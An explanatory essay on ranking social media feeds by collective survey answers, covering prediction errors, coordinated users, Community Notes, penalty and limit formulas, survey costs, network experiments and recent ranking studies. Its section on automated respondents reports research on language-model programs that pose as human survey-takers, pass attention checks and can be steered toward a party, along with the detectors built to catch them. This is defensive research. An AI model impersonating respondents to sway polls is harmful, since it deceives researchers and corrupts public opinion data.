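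A similar problem arises even if creators change nothing, because ranking by predicted score favors videos the model overestimates. Suppose a platform is choosing among 500 videos, all of which 60 percent of viewers would call good for the world, and the model's predictions are typically off by 5 points in either direction. If the errors are random, the largest overestimate will usually be about 15 points, so the top-ranked video will have a predicted score of about 75 percent, even though only 60 percent of viewers would call it good. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates.

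Ranking videos by predicted answers can still help despite such errors. In tests by Meta and Kuaishou, it improved the new answers that users gave. But A/B tests are poor at detecting whether creators adapt, because the same creators post to both groups of users and any change they make affects both. Creators also have little reason to change if the new ranking covers only a small part of their audience. Public accounts of these systems don't include figures on how the gap between predicted and new answers changes in the months after launch.

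A company can measure that gap if it keeps some new survey answers out of the model's training, as YouTube does. A thousand answers about highly ranked videos would have a margin of error of about 3 points, small enough to detect a fall from 64 to 55. At Kuaishou's rate of fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, collecting them would take more than 10 million views. A huge platform could collect that many for one overall check, but not for separate checks on every subject and language. Setting answers aside also leaves fewer for improving the model.

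Checking only highly ranked videos would miss good ones that the model ranked too low. To find those, the platform would have to show some low-scoring videos to randomly chosen people and ask about them. Most of those videos probably deserve their low scores, so the check would make some people's feeds a little worse.

### Users who act together

People can also change a feed on purpose without answering a survey. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports an online survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, in which 32 said they had engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what other people saw. The paper also uses a mathematical model, first posted in 2025, to study what happens when users do this together.

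Their model represents a system that infers one person's tastes from the ratings of similar people. Because it has only some of the ratings, it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the weak ones. If most readers like bestsellers and a few prefer niche books, the system may drop the minority's pattern and recommend bestsellers to everyone. But if enough mainstream readers also rate a niche book highly, the pattern becomes strong enough to keep, and the system starts recommending niche books to the readers who like them. If the mainstream readers do this too much, the system will infer that they prefer niche books too.

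Fedorova and colleagues then simulated this with data from the book site Goodreads. In the simulation, 80 percent of the users who mainly liked the 30 most popular young-adult books boosted ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for readers of those niche books improved significantly, with very little loss of overall accuracy. Few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers, and the experiment doesn't show how well a small group would do.

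In this case, people who misstated their tastes made the recommendations better for others. A platform that removed all coordinated activity would lose that benefit, though people could also use the same methods to give a writer many insincere bad ratings.

Random invitations don't fully protect a survey score against such campaigns. Meta's survey prediction model, for example, uses predictions about engagement as inputs. If a group's likes and comments change those inputs, they could change the predicted survey answers for a video, even if nobody in the group sees the survey. Meta would have to look for coordinated engagement as well as false answers.

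### Automated respondents

Someone who wants more than one person's influence might use software to answer surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to complete whole surveys while playing a person with a particular age, income and education. It keeps its answers consistent and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

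When Westwood added one instruction to favor a party, the program chose that party's candidate for the 2028 presidential election at least 97 percent of the time, but still reported the party affiliation of the person it was playing. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers would have changed who was leading in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. Those polls were nearly tied and had about 1,600 respondents on average. A few dozen fake answers would matter much less in a poll where 70 percent of people were on one side.

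Researchers disagree about how often chatbots answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 answers from 12 survey companies, but 16 percent of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Prolific, a survey company with an interest in the result, paid for the study and built the detector. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't test the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood overstated the threat.

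In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tested their checks for AI respondents on 211 people in person. They kept the five checks that these people rarely failed and AI programs often failed, and published their materials. Only 2.4 percent of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five. On seven online survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent in a sample from Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so these rates aren't exact measures of how many respondents were AI.

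The best checks looked at how respondents behaved. The most effective one analyzed typing, and others used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) likewise found that programs that imitate a whole respondent can reduce text detectors to near-chance performance, but leave traces in their behavior. The browser agents tested in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer, but someone who wanted to manipulate a poll would presumably choose or instruct one that would answer without identifying itself.

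These checks work much better when they are secret. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build programs that would pass as human. The checks caught every program whose designer hadn't seen them. They never caught the program whose designer knew all five, although that designer did not attempt one of them. This program took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so nobody would use the program to earn money, but someone who wanted to change a poll might spend $324 for 52 answers.

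A company should therefore keep its checks secret and change them often. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether the checks work, which was Westwood's complaint about Prolific. Changing the survey question itself has bigger drawbacks, because the company can no longer compare this year's answers with last year's, and old answers may be unsuitable for training the model on the new wording. Keeping the question secret would also prevent users from knowing what they were deciding, but a platform can publish the question and hide only the checks.

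Faking responses is harder when a survey runs inside an app, because each respondent needs an account and an invitation. But low response rates give fake accounts more weight. Suppose a million accounts receive an invitation and 1,000 of them are fake. If 2 percent of real users answer and every fake account does, the company gets 19,980 real answers and 1,000 fake ones. The fake accounts are 0.1 percent of those invited but supply almost 5 percent of the answers. Real people who answer every survey to promote a cause are overrepresented in the same way.

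If the company can identify accounts that always answer, giving them less weight would remove much of this advantage. The company could also exclude new accounts and those with suspicious histories, but this might silence some real people who joined recently or behave unusually. It would still need an open channel for reports of rare harms, and would receive false reports through it.

### Agreement between opponents

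Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A majority of favorable ratings isn't enough for a note to appear. People who have usually disagreed in their past ratings must both find it helpful. The basic version of the method predicts each rating like this:

Predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

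The software estimates the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. When a note appeals mainly to one side, the last term accounts for its high ratings from that side, and its helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note if the helpfulness score is high enough.

A simplified example shows why this makes flooding difficult. Two camps rate two notes, and 90 percent of the ratings come from camp A:

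| | Camp A finds it helpful | Camp B finds it helpful | Average of all ratings | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note with broad support | 70% | 66% | 70% | 68% |

Counting all ratings equally would put the partisan note first, and camp A could raise its score further by recruiting more people. Giving the camps equal weight puts the other note first, however many people camp A recruits. The real system estimates viewpoints on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into two camps, but it gives similar protection against recruiting. Facebook had the same purpose when it looked for publishers that people with different reading habits trusted.

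Members of camp A could try to cheat by posing as members of camp B. They would have to rate many notes as camp B would, helping their opponents' notes, before using their false identity on the note they cared about. This would be a lot of work for people, but less of an obstacle for someone with thousands of automated accounts.

The rule also blocks accurate notes that one side refuses to accept, and waiting for agreement gives a false post time to spread. Both camps can also agree on something false. And requiring them to agree doesn't protect a small religious group they both dislike, because they already agree on hiding its posts.

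## Putting collective answers into the ranking formula

Even with honest answers from the right people, a platform's engineers still have to decide how much engagement to give up for a better collective rating. They could subtract a penalty from each post's score, set a limit for the whole feed, or let a panel choose the balance from time to time.

### A penalty on each post

A penalty adds one term to the ranking formula:

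Score = predicted engagement − w × predicted harm

Predicted harm is a model's estimate of the share of users who would call the post bad for the world, and w is the weight the company puts on that estimate. Suppose post A has predicted engagement of 0.9 and predicted harm of 0.6, while post B has 0.6 and 0.1.

| Weight on harm | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
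| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |

The order flips when the weight passes 0.6. Showing B instead of A gives up 0.3 of engagement and avoids 0.5 of harm, and 0.3 divided by 0.5 is 0.6. The weight is therefore an exchange rate between engagement and harm. At 0.6, the company would give up 6 points of predicted engagement to avoid 10 points of predicted harm.

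The harm term has to be the same for every viewer, unlike TikTok's prediction of who will object to a video. To get a collective score, the company would average the predictions over a cross-section of users. Cunningham and colleagues classify survey answers combined this way as a quality score, like a score for spam, and report that most platforms already give quality scores substantial weight. A collective term would therefore fit the existing kind of formula, though it would need new survey data.

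A 2022 Facebook analysis suggests that penalizing posts based on personal feedback can also improve answers to a question about public debate. The company trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3 percent. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

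The drawback of a penalty is that nobody can predict from its weight what the feed will look like. A weight of 0.6 might remove most of the posts people object to in a quiet month but far fewer in the week of an election, when those posts attract more engagement. Facebook had to set its weight by trial and error, and chose a mild penalty after a stronger one reduced the number of user sessions.

### A limit on the whole feed

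The company could instead decide how much predicted harm a feed may contain, and then show the most engaging posts that stay within that limit. Suppose a feed has three places, and the system can fill each with a more engaging post or a milder one:

| Place | More engaging post (engagement, harm) | Milder post (engagement, harm) | Engagement lost by switching | Harm avoided | Loss per unit of harm avoided |
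|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |

The three engaging posts have a total harm of 1.4. If the limit is 1.0, the system can meet it with the smallest loss of engagement, 0.1, by switching the post in second place. If the limit is 0.5, it has to switch the post in first place as well. Scoring every post with any harm weight between 0.6 and 2, such as 1, would produce the same feed, because those weights make these two switches worthwhile but not the third.

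The same reasoning works for a feed of any length. In mathematical terms, the company wants to maximize total engagement E while keeping total harm H at or below a limit L. The standard method is to maximize this expression instead:

E − w × (H − L)

L is a fixed number, so it doesn't affect the order of the posts. Dropping it leaves engagement minus w times harm, added up over the feed, which is the penalty formula again. Economists call w the shadow price of the limit because it measures how much engagement the company would gain by relaxing the limit slightly. If the most engaging feed already meets the limit, w is zero. With only three places in the feed, many weights give the same feed, and some limits fall between the harm totals that different weights produce. With millions of posts, each limit corresponds to almost exactly one weight.

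The company can find that weight by adjusting it after each survey:

New weight = old weight + step × (measured harm − limit)

Suppose the limit is that users should call no more than 20 percent of viewed posts bad for the world. If the latest survey finds 23 percent and the step is 2, the weight rises by 2 × 0.03, or 0.06. The survey figure should come from new answers, since creators may have learned to fool the model.

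With a fixed penalty, the amount of harm can vary, while a limit sets the amount of harm and lets the system adjust the penalty to meet it. A limit is therefore easier to explain and audit, but also more dangerous when the survey question is poor. If a war breaks out and people call accurate reports of it bad for the world, the measured rate of harm will rise, and the system will automatically demote those reports until the rate falls again.

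The company also has to choose whose feed the limit covers. An average over all users could hide a small group whose feeds are full of such posts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user. A collective limit could also focus on the users who see the most of these posts.

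### A panel that chooses the balance

Neither formula specifies who picks the weight or the limit. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recommending With, Not For* that designers usually do. In the process they describe, designers think of a change, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run an experiment. Users evaluate a design but seldom help decide what counts as a good result. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and other affected people to share that decision, including the people a post is about, which would cover the strangers in the supermarket video.

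A panel could not usefully answer the question "Should w be 0.6 or 0.8?" Asking which values matter would not be enough either. Stray and colleagues had about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups rate a list of values for recommender systems, and found the exercise useful for refining the list. But values conflict, and someone who rates both free expression and safety as very important has not said how much of one to give up for the other.

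Panel members could judge real feeds more easily. The company would test several weights in experiments and show the panel sample feeds and measured results from each. Members might compare a feed in which users call 20 percent of posts bad for the world with one in which they call 12 percent bad and spend three minutes less a day on the app. After hearing from experts and critics, each member would name the highest rate they would accept, and the company would use the median.

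The menu of feeds would have to be short. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies struggle even to find the weights that maximize retention, because they can test only a few combinations, each of which needs a large, long experiment. Any bias in how the company chose the feeds would also affect the panel's choice, so outside researchers should be able to add a feed.

Because panels meet rarely, they are better suited to choosing a limit than a weight, which might be wrong for the feed within months. If the panel sets the limit once a year, engineers can adjust the weight every week without changing the panel's decision. Outsiders could then check the latest survey to see whether the company had kept to the limit.

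### What a continuous survey costs

A limit means little unless someone keeps measuring. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the number of random answers that gives a margin of error of one percentage point is:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600

The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 95 percent confidence level. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which makes the estimate less precise, so a cautious company might double the sample to 19,200 responses. If 1 percent of the people invited respond, it would need about 1.9 million invitations for each measurement.

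A weekly reading would take about 100 million invitations a year. The average person would see one every five years on a platform with 500 million users, but ten a year on a platform with 10 million, where many would probably stop answering.

Facebook has already run a much larger survey, on COVID. In early 2021, it showed invitations to about 100 million Americans a month to get about 1.1 million answers, according to *Time trends, factors associated with, and reasons for COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. People saw the invitation between once a month and once every six months, depending on where they lived. *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* reports that an average of more than 350,000 people took part each week in the first year. The researchers kept a core set of questions fixed while changing others, and a collective survey could do the same.

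A company needs many more answers if it wants more than one overall figure. The difference between two monthly readings has a margin of error of 1.4 points, so detecting a one-point change would take twice as many answers each month. Separate readings for 20 countries would take 38 million invitations. The margin of error also excludes nonresponse bias, so the company would still need to check for it by paying some nonrespondents to answer.

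All of this is in addition to the answers that train the survey prediction model, which have to cover many posts, languages and subjects.

### Why answers about the platform don't attach to posts

A ranking formula cannot use Ruth's wish that the app did not exist. If she sees 200 posts a day, she has seen about 6,000 in the past month, and her answer does not indicate which of them to demote. The reason for her wish may not be any of those posts, because she is on the app to keep up with her friends' weekend plans.

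A company would struggle to measure statistically whether seeing a certain post makes people more likely to want the app gone. People who saw the post already differed from those who didn't, because the ranking system chose who saw it. Even with random assignment, the effect of one post would be tiny. If a post made viewers 0.01 percentage points more likely to want the app gone, the company would need about 390 million answers from people who saw it, and as many from people who didn't, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

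Answers about the platform can help a company choose between whole formulas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which companies pursue an objective: as a goal for the whole company, as a team's goal over six to twelve months, as a test that a new feature must pass before launch, and as a term in the ranking formula. Companies can use ratings of posts at all four levels, but answers about the platform only at the first two and occasionally the third.

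The word "occasionally" is needed because most launch tests last one or two weeks, and broad opinions barely move in that time. Even large changes to ranking have typically moved attitudes such as polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. On a yes-or-no question, that is at most 2.5 percentage points. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 6,300 answers in each group, which many platforms could collect, but detecting one a fifth as large takes 25 times as many. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major revision of its feed with the earlier version, which a comparison group had kept for six months. It found no difference in well-being.

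Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading such results as proof that ranking has no effect on society, partly because the experiments measure individuals one at a time.

### Effects that pass between users

An ordinary A/B test assumes that changing one person's feed affects nobody else. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017), which uses an experiment at LinkedIn, explains why this assumption fails for feeds. People whose feeds are ranked better like and share more posts, which changes what their connections see, including those in the comparison group.

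Suppose a new formula would cut the average user's angry replies by 20 a year if everyone had it, ten because the user's own feed was calmer and ten because the user's friends, with calmer feeds too, posted fewer provocative things. In a test that gives the formula to a random half of users, half of each user's friends have it. Users with the formula therefore write 15 fewer angry replies, and users without it write 5 fewer. The measured difference is 10, half the effect of giving everyone the formula.

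The remedy is to randomize whole communities. Engineers divide the network into clusters of people who mostly interact with each other and give everyone in a cluster the same feed. If 80 percent of a user's friends are in her own cluster, the same test would show a difference of 18.

Facebook tried both methods at once on a new design for replying to stories, which are short posts that soon disappear. The design changed what viewers saw, but the company also wanted to know how it affected the people who made the stories. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that randomizing individual viewers showed no significant effect on story creators, while randomizing clusters showed larger effects. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) describes a less resource-intensive method that LinkedIn developed. Each cluster consists of one person and her immediate connections.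 The company changes the connections' feeds and measures the effect on her, and it can do this dozens of times a year.

Sampling people in clusters requires more answers, because people in one community tend to think alike and each extra answer from the same place adds less information. With 100 answers per community and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbors' opinions, a company needs about six times as many answers as it would from unrelated individuals to be equally precise.

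For collective traps, though, nothing can replace an experiment that changes the platform for whole groups. A company could turn off autoplay at 50 randomly chosen universities for a term, leave it on at 50 others, and then ask all of the students whether they want it on or off for everyone. Students at the first 50 would answer from shared experience instead of having to imagine the change, as they would in a hypothetical survey.

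A test can also end before a change to the feed has had its full effect. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down by 3 percent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Long-running comparison groups, which companies call holdouts, avoid this problem. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users. But these groups consist of scattered individuals, so they too miss effects that spread between friends. A holdout made up of whole communities and kept for a year or more would address both problems. Only the platforms can run one, because outside researchers who change feeds through a browser extension can't alter a whole group's experience together, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) acknowledges.

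### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Outsiders have still learned a good deal from experiments with browser extensions. The largest, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 American presidential election. Three came from a competition judged by experts, and the organizers chose the other two.

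The researchers recruited Americans who used at least one of the three sites on a computer and asked them to install a Chrome extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned a changed list. The comparison group's posts also went through the server but came back in the original order, so that any delay was the same for everyone. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week make up the sample. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with surveys at sign-up, just before the election and just before the inauguration.

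The five rankings worked as follows:

- **Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a language model scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Bridging minus toxicity** also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
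- **Added news** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.
- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.

The table gives each ranking's effects compared with the ordinary feeds. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

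| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging minus toxicity | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
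| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Polarization here means how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. On a 100-point scale, this gap narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. The researchers compare this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that increase. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an earlier experiment on X that produced a change of 2.1 points after ten days. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general.

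The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. Even if the rankings had done nothing, at least one outcome would have had a 40 percent chance of looking significant, assuming the outcomes were independent. The 1.5-point change on the 100-point scale just misses the 5 percent significance level by itself. Among people who had not used X on their computers before the experiment, the effect on polarization was about half as large and not significant. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found changes of similar size.

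The results on time are the most useful for a company. The rankings reduced participants' time on Facebook by about 7 percent but increased it on X by about 11 percent, so a platform's existing feed does not always hold attention best. The averages for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, even though diverse approval had the opposite effect on X, so they may be a poor guide to the other three. The extension also recorded time only on computers, and participants may have moved some of their Facebook use to phones.

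Reported experience declined slightly, mostly because of the added news and the challenges to stereotypes. The decline was concentrated among Democrats, whose candidate lost the election during the experiment. Added news reduced polarization the most but also worsened reported experience the most. A panel concerned with political hostility might keep it, but a company that judged it by users' own experience would drop it. Bridging minus toxicity reduced polarization by almost as much without significantly harming experience, so it is the better candidate for a first trial.

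The rankings had no significant overall effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, and beliefs about how much the other party supports it. Even people who received extra news did no better on a news quiz.

None of the rankings used survey answers from a platform's own users about what is good for everyone. Bridging minus toxicity is the penalty formula with weights the researchers chose. Diverse approval is closer to a collective rating because it looks for posts that both parties would value, but its approval ratings came from a language model, and the researchers did not systematically check them against those of real partisans. Diverse approval had the smallest effect on polarization and reduced time spent on X by half a minute a day. This is a reason to test real survey answers before relying on simulated ones.

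The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts and creators would adapt. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. The experiment cost more than $400,000, mostly for recruitment, and they report that they briefly exhausted the supply of participants from market research firms. A platform could run a larger version with users it already has.

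### A penalty tested on Bluesky

A second experiment from the same election used feeds that researchers had built from scratch. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how a team led by William Brady assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one promoted constructive posts and penalized toxic political posts and people who post very often. The results appeared in *Nature*.

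Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. The feed with penalties contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* shows that a light penalty can reduce the share of toxic posts in a feed. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one, so a constructive post with 690 likes ranked level with a toxic one with 1,000. In simulated feeds of 250 posts, this reduced the toxic share from 4.3 to 2.8 percent, close to the 2.9 percent among Bluesky posts generally.

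The toxicity score estimates whether a human rater would call a post rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Like a collective rating, it is the same for every viewer. The experiment can't show whether a penalty would make people use an app less, because it required participants to log in twice a day. Higher enjoyment is encouraging, but a company would want to see how much people use the app when logging in is optional.

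### Whether any platform does this today

No large platform is publicly known to rank its main feed today by predicted answers to a collective question. Facebook came closest when it approved the milder version of its "bad for the world" model in 2020, and nothing public shows whether that model is still running. In its current explanation of its ranking, Meta mentions the personal question of whether a post was "worth your time." Neither X's published formula nor TikTok's suitability survey produces a collective score.

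These formulas contain many terms that the companies don't publish, so a formula could include collective answers without outsiders knowing. Companies also use scores that stand in for a collective judgment, such as ratings by trained evaluators, but those evaluators apply the company's definition of quality, not the public's.

Small projects have gone further. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a service that uses a database of volunteers' judgments to recommend videos and aims to make recommendations better for society. The project had to appeal for more contributors and for money to hire developers. A large platform would have neither problem, and it could invite 1.9 million people to answer a question this week by giving up one place in each of their feeds.
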